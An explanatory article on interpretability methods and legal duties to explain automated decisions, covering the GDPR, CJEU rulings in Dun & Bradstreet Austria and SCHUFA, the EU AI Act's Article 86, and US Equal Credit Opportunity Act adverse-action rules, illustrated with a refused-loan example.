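# Interpretability research and the legal duty to explain AI decisions

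## What is interpretability, and what is a legal duty to explain?

Interpretability is research into how a trained AI model turns its inputs into its outputs, in terms that people can check. A legal duty to explain is a rule that requires whoever builds or uses such a model to account for it to a person it affects, an employee who supervises it, or a public authority. Banks, employers and public offices use trained models to make or prepare decisions about people. Europe, the United States and other jurisdictions have such rules, but whether anyone can fully comply with them depends partly on what interpretability research can achieve.

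### A refused loan

Suppose a woman asks a bank to lend her €10,000. The bank feeds 20 facts about her into a model, including her income, her postcode and the age of her account. The model is a neural network, which is made of many simple calculations arranged in layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each fact by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. The units in the next layer do the same with the first layer's results. The network's final output is 0.14, the estimated probability that she will fail to repay. The bank refuses everyone above 0.10, so it refuses her.

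A training procedure, rather than a person, set the weights, adjusting them step by step until the network's outputs fitted the records of past borrowers. With two layers of 100 units, the network has 12,301 weights, counting the constants. The bank could print them all, and anyone could use the printout to calculate the 0.14 by hand, but they still wouldn't know why the bank refused her. The first layer mixes her income with the other 19 facts in 100 different sums, and the second layer mixes those sums again, so no line of the printout corresponds to "she earns too little". People call such a model opaque, or a black box, even when its owner hides nothing.

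*European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) uses the researcher Jenna Burrell's distinction between three barriers to understanding an algorithm's decisions: a company may conceal how it decides, most people cannot read code, and the mathematics of a model with very many dimensions does not match the way humans reason. A court can order a company to disclose, and a competent writer can put a document into plain words. Neither helps with the mismatch, which interpretability research tries to address.

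Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the system. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, define it as a person's lack of knowledge about the elements of a system that matter for their purposes. An engineer may know enough to keep the bank's network running, while the applicant knows too little to appeal. The same network can therefore be clear enough to meet one legal duty but too opaque to meet another.

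### Reasons, oversight and evidence

When a company decides about an applicant by purely automated means, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, obliges it to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the body that uses the system, for certain high-risk uses. She needs the reasons to use her rights under Article 22 of the GDPR, which lets her ask for a human to step in, put her side and contest the decision. Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, say she must at least be able to understand the refusal well enough to work out whether she has a discrimination claim, which she can do without knowing what a neural network is.

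The bank's loan officer, by contrast, has to decide whether to trust the 0.14 on his screen this time. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, which Kästner and Crook quote, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, notice when it malfunctions, and intervene. Knowing where the model tends to go wrong helps him more than reasons for one refusal. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers found that if they stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP would classify the apple as a phone, a failure that ordinary reliability tests had not predicted. An overseer who knew of this weakness would distrust CLIP's classification of any picture with writing in it.

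The bank's duties to the applicant also depend on what the officer does. Draft guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which Selbst and Powles cite, count human oversight as meaningful only if the overseer has the authority and competence to change the decision. If the officer accepts every score without question, the decision still counts as automated and the GDPR's duties towards the applicant still apply.

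Finally, authorities want evidence about the system as a whole. *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally* (Mostowy, 2022) separates general explanations of how a system works, which go to authorities and auditors, from explanations of a single decision. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) similarly sorts EU rules by audience. Transparency gives individuals the logic of the model, while audits let designers, programmers and certifiers test whether an algorithm performs as intended and whether its results are discriminatory or unjustified.

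A simulation by Goodman and Flaxman shows why the reasons for one applicant's decision cannot replace that evidence. They generated populations of 500 borrowers, white and non-white, who all had a 95% chance of repaying. The simulated lender made a loan only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for an applicant's repayment probability was above 90%. White applicants always got loans, but non-white applicants got none when they made up less than 30% of the population, because the lender had too little data on them to be confident they would repay. A refused applicant could check her whole file and find nothing wrong, but an inspector with all the decisions would see the pattern.

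### Four families of method

The bank could have avoided much of the difficulty by using a model simple enough to read directly, such as a scorecard that awards points for income and years at the same address and sets a pass mark. The applicant could then see where she lost points. But as Goodman and Flaxman note, linear models of this sort can represent only simple relationships.

Post-hoc explanation applies a separate method to the decision afterwards, leaving the network unchanged. Methods such as SHAP and LIME give each input factor (each piece of data about her) an attribution score, a number for how much it contributed to the 0.14. A counterfactual explanation instead states a change in the input that would have turned the refusal into an approval.

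Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation inside the model. Kästner and Crook compare it to biology because researchers treat the trained network like an organism, looking for parts with an identifiable function and altering them to see whether the behaviour changes as expected. In CLIP, researchers found units that respond to both pictures and written words, which explained the mislabelled apple.

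The last family applies to models that produce language. Such a model can write out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers. A bank that used one could also ask it why it had turned the woman down. Both explanations are in plain words, but nothing guarantees that they describe the computation that produced the answer.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what produced the output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces its reader. The two are easy to confuse, but an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

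Suppose the bank writes to the applicant that her income is too low for the sum she wanted, and both she and the loan officer believe it. An engineer then raises the income in her file from €2,400 to €3,400 a month and runs the network again. It outputs 0.13, still a refusal. He restores the original income, changes her postcode to one on the other side of town, and gets 0.08, an approval. The bank's explanation was plausible but unfaithful to how the network reached its decision. It was also harmful, since she may spend a year looking for better-paid work instead of asking a lawyer about the postcode. Goodman and Flaxman warn that where a district has many minority or low-income residents, a lender that uses geography is in effect using race and income.

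An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. If the bank tells her that her postcode determined the decision, the explanation is faithful, but she may think it is a clerical error because where she lives seems unrelated to whether she pays her debts. The printout of 12,301 numbers is even more faithful, but it would convince nobody.

The applicant has only the letter, so she can judge only whether the explanation is plausible. Someone has to run the model to test whether the explanation is faithful. In an Austrian case (the judgment is on BAILII, a free database of case law), a phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet then gave her information showing that her credit standing was very good. She could tell that something was wrong because this contradicted the refusal. If the account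 had been wrong but consistent with the refusal, she would not have had that clue.

### The dispute over a "right to explanation"

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. In June 2016 Goodman and Flaxman argued that it would "effectively create" a right to explanation, which would let a user ask why an algorithm had made a particular decision about her. They held that any adequate explanation must at least show how input factors relate to predictions, so that people could find out, for example, whether a model is less likely to recommend a loan if the applicant belongs to a minority. The press quickly took up the claim, but the legal argument behind it was thin. Selbst and Powles point out that the argument also changed between versions. The first version relied on Recital 71 of the GDPR, and a later one dropped the recital and relied on Articles 13 and 14.

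Recital 71 is the only place in the GDPR that expressly mentions a right to obtain an explanation of a decision. A recital is a paragraph in the preamble of an EU law, which helps courts interpret the articles but is not binding by itself. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) argues from this that the GDPR creates no binding right to an explanation. The binding safeguards listed in Article 22 are human intervention, the right to express a view and the right to contest the decision, with no mention of an explanation. During drafting, the European Parliament wanted the explanation in the binding article, the Council of member states proposed putting it in the preamble, and the final text followed the Council. The paper concludes that the legislators left the right out on purpose.

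Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining one decision. For example, before a credit decision, a company can tell an applicant what types of data the system considers and how her score may affect her interest rate. It can tell her which of her data counted towards her score, and with what weight, only after the decision. Articles 13 and 14 require the company to inform her around the time it collects the data, which is before the decision, so Wachter and colleagues read them as covering only the system in general. They read the right of access in Article 15 just as narrowly, and called the resulting right a "right to be informed". This right applies only to decisions that a machine takes alone and that have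 legal or similarly significant effects.

Selbst and Powles replied in the same year that a right to meaningful information about the logic is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They also disputed the distinction itself, arguing that a trained model is generally deterministic, so the same input gives the same output, and there are no special rules for special cases. A complete account of the system, together with the applicant's data, therefore already explains her refusal.

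This is correct but of limited use to the applicant. The 12,301 weights of the bank's network are a complete account of the system, but she can't learn from them why she was refused. Selbst and Powles concede that machine learning systems often can't be explained at either level, and neither side thought that the GDPR requires a complete account. When the account is partial, the distinction between explaining the system and explaining a decision matters again, because a company can list all 20 input factors without explaining why it refused her.

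Their argument from purpose is stronger. They argued that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, presumably someone without technical training, and has to let her use her rights, above all the right to contest. Even an accurate general description fails that test if it leaves her unable to contest the decision. But they took no position on whether the GDPR requires an explanation tailored to her own case. The two camps were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Both accepted that the company must explain something about the logic involved, and the open question was how much.

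Neither paper settled what to do if nobody can supply the explanation. Selbst and Powles argued that if the law requires something a technology cannot provide, nobody may use that technology unless either it or the law changes. A 2018 post on the University of Oxford law faculty's blog reached a similar conclusion. It argued that a company can state the criteria behind a decision only if it knows them, so to that extent its algorithm "may not be a 'black box'". In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter and Mittelstadt, now with Chris Russell, still held that no binding right to an explanation existed. They proposed telling people what would have had to be different for the decision to change, which a company can often find out without looking inside the model.

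In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the argument over whether the right exists when it ruled in the Austrian woman's case. The explanation must enable her "to understand and challenge the automated decision", according to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

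## What must a person be told under European law?

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), is the main authority on what a company has to tell people about an automated decision. The case concerned an Austrian woman whom the court papers call CK. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the right of access to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The judgment became final, but the firm still told her nothing more. A second lawsuit led to a reference to the CJEU, which settled what the firm had to tell her.

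### The €10 phone contract

Before CK won, the firm had sent her a score and told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The Federal Administrative Court held that she could not work out from this how the firm had arrived at the score. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the judgment, rejected her request because it thought the firm had done enough. She then sued in Vienna's administrative court.

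That court had to tell the firm exactly what to do, so it appointed an expert. According to the expert, CK should receive at least:

- the personal data about her that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the firm had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value (if everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same points, for example, she should know that)

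The expert also wanted the firm to hand over the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could check the other information. A firm could easily invent a formula that yields one person's score, but it would be much harder to invent one that also yields a year of other people's scores.

The information CK received showed a very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal, so the Vienna court had good reason to want a check. The court reasoned that a right of access would be useless if companies could give false information undetected. In February 2022 it asked the Court of Justice what makes information "meaningful", whether CK must be able to verify it, and what happens when the firm claims a trade secret.

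### When a score is already the decision

Article 15(1)(h) is tied to automated decisions in the sense of Article 22, which are those a machine makes alone. A credit agency such as Dun & Bradstreet can therefore object that it only sells information and that its customers make the decisions, as the phone company did when it turned CK down.

In a case that the Court decided in December 2023 (C-634/21), the German credit agency SCHUFA had calculated the probability that an applicant would repay a loan, and a bank had decided on the loan. SCHUFA relied on this division of labour. The Court suspended CK's case until it had ruled on SCHUFA's. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, the Court held that calculating the probability is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly on" it.

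The judges worried that otherwise the applicant would get no explanation. The agency would not owe her one because it had made no decision. The bank might owe her one but would be unable to give it, because it generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores.

The bank in the earlier example might buy the 0.14 score from an agency instead of calculating it. If the bank still refuses everyone above 0.10, the agency has legally made an automated decision by producing the score, and must explain it. The applicant has a weaker case if the loan officer weighs the score with other factors and approves a quarter of the people above the line. The Court did not say how often a score must determine the outcome. It did not need to, because in SCHUFA's case a poor score led to refusal almost every time. EU Law Radar, applying the test to an expert's report that software helped to produce,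 concludes that a human signature proves very little.

Article 22 also allows the agency to take such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. If the agency relies on the contract or her consent, it must also give her the article's safeguards, such as human intervention.

After SCHUFA, the Court asked the Vienna judges whether they still needed an answer. They did, because SCHUFA had established who must explain a score, but the judges wanted to know how much the explanation must contain.

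### The explanation CK can demand

The CJEU reasoned that the information is meant to help a person contest an automated decision or give her view on it, which she cannot properly do without understanding the reasons for it. The court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it reached about her.

The ruling largely supports Selbst and Powles's argument from purpose. The right includes an explanation of the individual result, which Wachter and colleagues had thought Article 15 left out. The judges also cited Recital 71, part of the non-binding preamble, to interpret a binding article. It is still a right of access, so a person has to ask for the explanation.

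The judges based part of their holding on a comparison of translations. The English "meaningful" can mean that information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The Dutch version uses a word for "useful", and the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant". The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must satisfy all of them. The Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles" where the English has "logic", and the judges included both in their answer.

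Under that answer (paragraphs 58 and 66 of the judgment), CK can require the firm to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" when it automatically used her data to reach a particular result, such as a credit profile. The firm must give her the relevant information in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form.

The judges said that a company cannot satisfy the duty merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person affected must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, and the Court of Justice of the European Union adds in its press release that they must also understand how the company used them. A company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

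The bank would not meet its duty to explain by sending the refused applicant the 12,301 weights of its network, because those are a mere formula. Going through what each of the 200 units computed would also fail, because that is a description of every step. A letter saying that the bank considered 20 facts and weighted them equally would repeat Dun & Bradstreet's mistake, because she would know what went in but not why she was refused.

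The bank would do better to tell her that it refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 0.10, that hers was 0.14, and that with the same income and a postcode on the other side of town it would have been 0.08. The judges had a similar explanation in mind when they said that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though they did not call it that. They left the finding to the Vienna court, and did not say that such a statement is always enough or that a company must give one.

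Selbst and Powles had asked what happens when nobody can explain a model. If complexity is no excuse, a bank that cannot explain its network's decisions breaks the law each time a refused applicant asks and gets no adequate answer. The judges did not say that the bank must stop using the network, but it seems to have no other way to comply unless it replaces the network or finds a method that explains it.

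### What became of the expert's list

The Court didn't go through the expert's list item by item. The formula alone would not be an explanation, and the judges repeated guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that a company need not disclose its full algorithm. CK's right to see the data about her and check that they are correct comes from the general right of access in the opening words of Article 15(1), not from the provision on logic.

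The Vienna court had also asked whether information is meaningful only if the person can check that it is accurate, meaning that the decision really rested on it. The judges answered this together with the question of content and gave CK no right to verify the explanation herself, which is the weakest part of the ruling from her point of view.

The judges did address the contradiction she had noticed. If the firm never gave her the profile it had made for the phone company, she can get it through the right of access, because a profile a company generates about someone is also personal data. If the Vienna court finds that this "actual" profiling took place, the firm must also explain the difference between it and the result it reported to her on the basis of equal weighting.

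### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued from the start that its method was a trade secret. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known in the trade, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily qualify. This was a very strong defence under Austrian law, because the country's data protection act generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret of the company or someone else.

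The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A member state cannot decide in advance whether the company's secret outweighs the person's right, because the two have to be weighed in each case. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much of it the person gets to see. The judges recalled that, according to the GDPR's preamble, this weighing should not end in a refusal to give the person any information.

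Dun & Bradstreet can therefore no longer decide for itself whether its information is secret. To claim that it is, the company has to show the information to an official. Officials at data protection authorities are bound by professional confidentiality under the GDPR.

It is unclear how often secrecy will conflict with the explanation itself. A formula is not an adequate explanation anyway, and a bank reveals very little of its model by telling an applicant how a different postcode would have affected the decision. Secrecy matters more when someone wants to check the explanation. The expert's year of scores consists of other people's data, and a competitor could use it to reconstruct the method, so it would go to the court before any of it went to CK. She would receive an explanation she can understand, and the judge could use the scores to check whether it is true. The ruling does not oblige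 the judge to make that check, and a judge may well need help with it, as the Vienna court did.

### Two newer rights

Two more recent laws add further rights. Directive 2023/2225, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, covers consumer credit. The AI Act covers the sensitive uses listed in its Annex III, including credit scoring and hiring.

| Provision | Trigger | Who must explain | Content | Exceptions | Applies from |
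|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | A request from a person subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The controller (the body responsible for using the data), including a credit agency if lenders draw strongly on its score | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and the significance and expected consequences for her | An authority or court weighs trade secrets and other people's data; EU or national law may restrict the right if it respects its essence | May 2018 |
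| GDPR Article 22 | The same kind of decision | The controller | No explanation in the article's own text; human intervention, a chance to give her view and to contest | The article permits such decisions where necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision; also a chance to give her view and ask for a review | Credit outside the directive, such as mortgages and most loans above €100,000 | 20 November 2026 |
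| AI Act Article 86 | A decision that the deployer bases on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | Critical infrastructure; exceptions in EU or national law; cases where other EU law already gives the right | 2 August 2026 in the original Act; doubtful in practice before December 2027 |

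The newer rights can apply even when a person makes the decision. If the bank's loan officer genuinely decides, with the 0.14 as one consideration, the bank is outside Article 22 of the GDPR and the applicant cannot rely on the ruling in CK's case. The credit directive requires only that the assessment involved automated processing, and Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output.

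The AI Act is also narrower because it covers only AI systems. If Dun & Bradstreet calculated its score with a fixed formula written by a person, that formula might not count as an AI system. The GDPR applies to any automated processing, however simple.

The duty to explain also falls on different companies under different laws. Under the GDPR, after SCHUFA, the agency that calculates an influential score must explain it. The credit directive puts the duty on the lender, and the AI Act puts it on the deployer, which may have bought the score from the agency. A lender may therefore have to explain a calculation it has never seen, a difficulty that also concerned the judges in SCHUFA. It will have to get the information from the agency by contract, or from the system's provider, which must give deployers usable information under Article 13 of the AI Act.

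Article 86 of the AI Act probably also requires less. A bank could describe the "role" of its system by saying that the system estimates the risk and the bank refuses everyone above 0.10. The "main elements" of the decision would then be the score and the limit. The text doesn't make clear whether the bank must also explain what produced the score. The applicant's case is supported by Recital 171, under which the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. Someone told only that their score was 0.14 would have little basis for contesting the refusal.

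Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation, so a refused borrower will usually rely on the GDPR or, from November 2026, on the credit directive. Article 86 will matter more to people such as job applicants whom a human recruiter turns down after looking at a machine's ranking.

### When Article 86 takes effect

Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported in February 2025 that Article 86(1) would apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The August 2028 date does not affect Article 86, which covers only Annex III uses.

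The December 2027 date is harder. Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the Act, whereas the main duties for high-risk systems are in Chapter III. A refused applicant can therefore argue that her right began in August 2026 and was not postponed. The bank can answer that the right applies only to high-risk systems, and that Article 6, which defines them, is in the same chapter as the postponed duties. She could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists.

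Both readings are arguable, but the bank's has a practical reason in its favor, since the bank may not have the information it needs to explain the system until the provider's duties apply. Someone refused a loan or a job in late 2026 may not be able to rely on Article 86.

GDPR Article 22 may also change. In November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, the European Commission proposed to clarify that a company may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. This would make it easier to automate decisions, but people would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the change, and until they do, the Court's reading of the existing text stands.

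### Two cases from Sofia

The Sofia District Court asked about Article 86 long before the article could apply. In the first case, the mobile operator Yettel had sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech, the customer argued that Article 86(1) covered the operator's automatic calculation of fees. *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists the 17 questions the court sent to the Court of Justice of the European Union in November 2024. The Sofia court asked whether the customer may learn which algorithm calculates his invoices and what goes into it, and whether a court may demand the source code. It also asked whether he can be made to pay part of the legal costs if the company explained the algorithm only after suing him.

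The question about costs is a good one, because an explanation that arrives during a lawsuit comes too late to help someone decide whether to go to court. But the case is poorly suited to interpreting Article 86, because Annex III does not list phone bills and the customer therefore probably has no right under that article. Several of the other questions are about compensation for ending a contract early and have nothing to do with AI.

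In July 2025 the Sofia court sent the Court of Justice a second reference in the dispute between Yettel and the same customer. The Court dismissed it in December 2025 as manifestly inadmissible for lack of sufficient information (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026).

The other case (C-245/25) is between two Bulgarian insurers, and EU Law Radar still listed it as pending in August 2026. An expert witness had used software to help produce his report, adapted it to European standards, and checked its results against his own knowledge. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026), which appears to describe the same reference, reports that the software simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The Sofia court asked whether the software counts as high-risk, and whether the expert's own check satisfies the right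 to an explanation or he must give a full account of the algorithm, including elementary calculations. It also asked whether it may refer questions about rules that do not apply yet.

EU Law Radar doubts that the software is high-risk on a literal reading of Annex III, which covers systems that assist a judicial authority, because an expert witness isn't one. It adds that bias and error do the same damage whoever runs the software, because the output ends up in the same judgment. It also warns that a duty to explain the algorithm in full would make proprietary software effectively unusable in court, because no vendor would disclose that much.

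That warning seems too strong after CK's case, where the judges separated what the affected person must be able to understand from what a court may see to settle a dispute over secrecy. They could do the same under Article 86, so that the insurers receive a short explanation and the judge can ask for the protected details. They have not yet ruled whether the article allows this.

### What "actually applied" demands

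The judges added the word "actually" in their answer; it does not appear in Article 15(1)(h). CK's case shows why they needed it. Dun & Bradstreet had given her a short account that was easy to follow, with a score and a sentence about equal weighting. If the Vienna court is right about the facts, this account did not describe the profiling that lost her the contract. Under a rule that required only clear and concise information, she would have had little ground to object.

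In the terms used earlier, the Court requires explanations to be faithful. Even a clear explanation breaches the duty if it describes something other than what produced the result. The bank's letter saying that the applicant's income was too low fails for this reason. It fails even though the bank acted in good faith, because the bank must explain the procedure it actually applied, whatever procedure it thought it was applying.

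The Court also ruled out giving people the full formula, the most faithful account available, because they could not understand it. The company therefore has to leave things out, and those omissions can mislead people. The judges did not say how much a short explanation may omit before it stops describing the procedure actually applied.

Even the kind of explanation the judges suggested can go wrong in this way. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank writes to refuse her a loan and tells her she would get it with a balance of $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. The bank's statement is correct for a 32-year-old with exactly $14,000, but she has assumed that it will still hold when she is two years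 older and that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good. Both assumptions can be false if the bank's model is complicated, and she cannot tell from the letter whether it is.

A court could regard that letter as a true account of the procedure applied to her, or as too short on detail for her to act on. CK's case does not settle which, but it makes it risky for a bank to base the letter on what its staff believe about the model. Before the bank gives her income as the reason, it has to raise the income in her file and run the model again to see whether the result changes.

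## What reasons must be given in the United States and elsewhere?

Since March 1977, lenders in the United States have had to tell applicants why they were refused credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion and similar characteristics, and Congress added the duty to explain because giving reasons makes it harder to discriminate. The duty covers every "adverse action", which includes refusing credit, withdrawing it and worsening its terms. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies whether a person or a machine made the decision.

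Under the U.S. Code's *Scope of prohibition*, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it can either send written reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to request them. If she does, it has 30 days to answer. Either way, the statement must contain "the specific reasons".

### Specific and principal reasons

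Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. A lender cannot just say that the applicant missed its minimum score or did not meet its internal standards. The bank in the earlier example would break this rule if it told the applicant only that her risk was 0.14 and its limit was 0.10, although that might be enough under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

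The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, lenders need not give a fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender cannot omit a principal reason because it seems odd. For example, if the age of an applicant's car counted heavily against her, the letter must include that as a reason.

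The EU's Court of Justice made the same demand for faithfulness in CK's case, but the American lender has to tell the applicant much less. It need not describe how or why a factor hurt her. The letter may say "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short or how many more years she would need.

When a model and a loan officer both take part in a credit decision, the reasons for a denial must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the model rejects the applicant, the reasons must be factors in the model. If the applicant passes the model and the loan officer then denies the application, the reasons must be what the officer considered in the file. If the score falls in a gray band and the officer denies the application, the letter must include reasons from both the model and the officer's review.

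### How lenders choose the reasons

Lenders usually keep a list of short phrases, called reason codes, and match them to the factors that counted most against the applicant. With a scorecard, lenders can find those factors by simple arithmetic. Suppose a lender awards points for five factors and approves anyone with 200 or more, and an applicant gets 147.

| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants who barely passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
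|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 10 | 35 | 25 | 38 | 28 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 30 | 48 | 18 | 50 | 20 |
| Income | 40 | 50 | 10 | 62 | 22 |
| Bank references | 22 | 30 | 8 | 33 | 11 |
| Existing debts | 45 | 40 | none | 52 | 7 |
| Total | 147 | 203 | | 235 | |

The CFPB lets a lender pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either the people who barely passed or everyone who applied. If this lender gives four reasons, both methods produce the same four. If it gives two, she will read "time at address" and "recent credit inquiries" under one method, and "time at address" and "income" under the other. The model and her file are the same in both cases, but she might stop applying for other loans for a few months after the first letter, or look for a better-paid job after the second.

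A neural network doesn't assign points to individual factors, so a lender that uses one needs another method of choosing reasons. Lenders typically use SHAP or a similar tool to give each input factor an attribution score, sort the factors that raised the risk, and look up the phrases for the top few. The CFPB's commentary allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two scorecard comparisons. It is hard to see how a lender could show this for a network, which has no points to compare. Whether attribution scores identify the right factors is a separate, empirical question.

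### One sample notice

Regulation B comes with model letters, and according to the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a lender that properly uses the right one has met its duty. The CFPB's *Regulation B Sample Form* (2022) is the letter for an applicant turned down by a scoring system. It says that her application did not earn enough points and gives four reasons why she scored worse than other applicants: too few bank references, too short a credit history, her "type of occupation", and recent inquiries about her credit.

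The rest of the letter names the agency that supplied her credit report, explains how to get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it, and gives her credit score and the factors that lowered it. Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to list these factors. They do not replace the lender's own reasons.

Someone with this letter can check whether the agency has counted her inquiries correctly. She can do much less with "type of occupation", because she doesn't learn which occupations score better or how close she came to approval. The letter contains no counterfactual explanation of the kind the European judges suggested in CK's case.

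### The two circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) told the agencies that enforce the law that lenders have no exemption when their models are too complicated for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if this leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own methods is no defense. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar position on complexity almost three years later.

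A footnote went further than anything in the European judgment. It warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders who rely on them must be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". A lender that ran SHAP on its network would need evidence that the top four factors drove the decision before listing them in a letter.

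The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addresses lenders that tick the closest reason on the sample form. If a model refuses someone because of her profession, the agency wrote, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would likely break the law, even if the lender sees her profession as a clue to her future income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops probably has to name the type of shop, its location or the goods, because "purchasing history" is too vague. The Federal Trade Commission had already accused one company, CompuCredit, in 2008 of reducing people's credit limits for behavior such as shopping at pawn shops and night clubs.

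On this reading, the bank's letter about the applicant's income would be unlawful, because the postcode decided her case. The bank would have to name her postcode or the location of her home, but it would not have to tell her that an address across town would have lowered the risk to 0.08.

### What remains after the withdrawal

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 guidance documents that the agency withdrew that day. The withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the agency did not question the analysis or conclusions of any of the documents. It generally withdrew them because it no longer wanted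 to issue guidance.

The circulars did not create the duty, and the CFPB wrote in the 2023 one that circulars do not "impose any legal requirements on external parties". The statute still requires specific reasons and has no exception for complicated models. Regulation B still requires the principal reasons, and its commentary requires them to describe the factors the lender actually scored. A court could reach the conclusions of both circulars from these texts.

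Refused applicants mainly lost the footnote on validation, because the surviving texts do not mention post-hoc methods. A lender can argue that it chose a reputable tool and reported its output. The applicant can answer that reasons must be accurate, and that nobody knows whether they are until somebody tests them. The wording seems to favor her argument, but no federal guidance now supports it, and she would have to make it in court.

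The CFPB has also limited what an applicant can do with an accurate reason. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three main changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. None concerns the notices, but one removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral rule that harmed a protected group more than others. An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of her postcode, and that most of her neighbors belong to a minority, can no longer use Regulation B to bring an effects-test claim. Advocacy groups have sued to overturn the change. The National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* argues that even if they win, lenders that followed the amended rule in good faith may escape liability for what they did in the meantime, because ECOA protects anyone who relies on an official rule that a court later strikes down.

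### Software that a doctor can check

American medical-device law focuses instead on informing professionals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that gives recommendations to clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.

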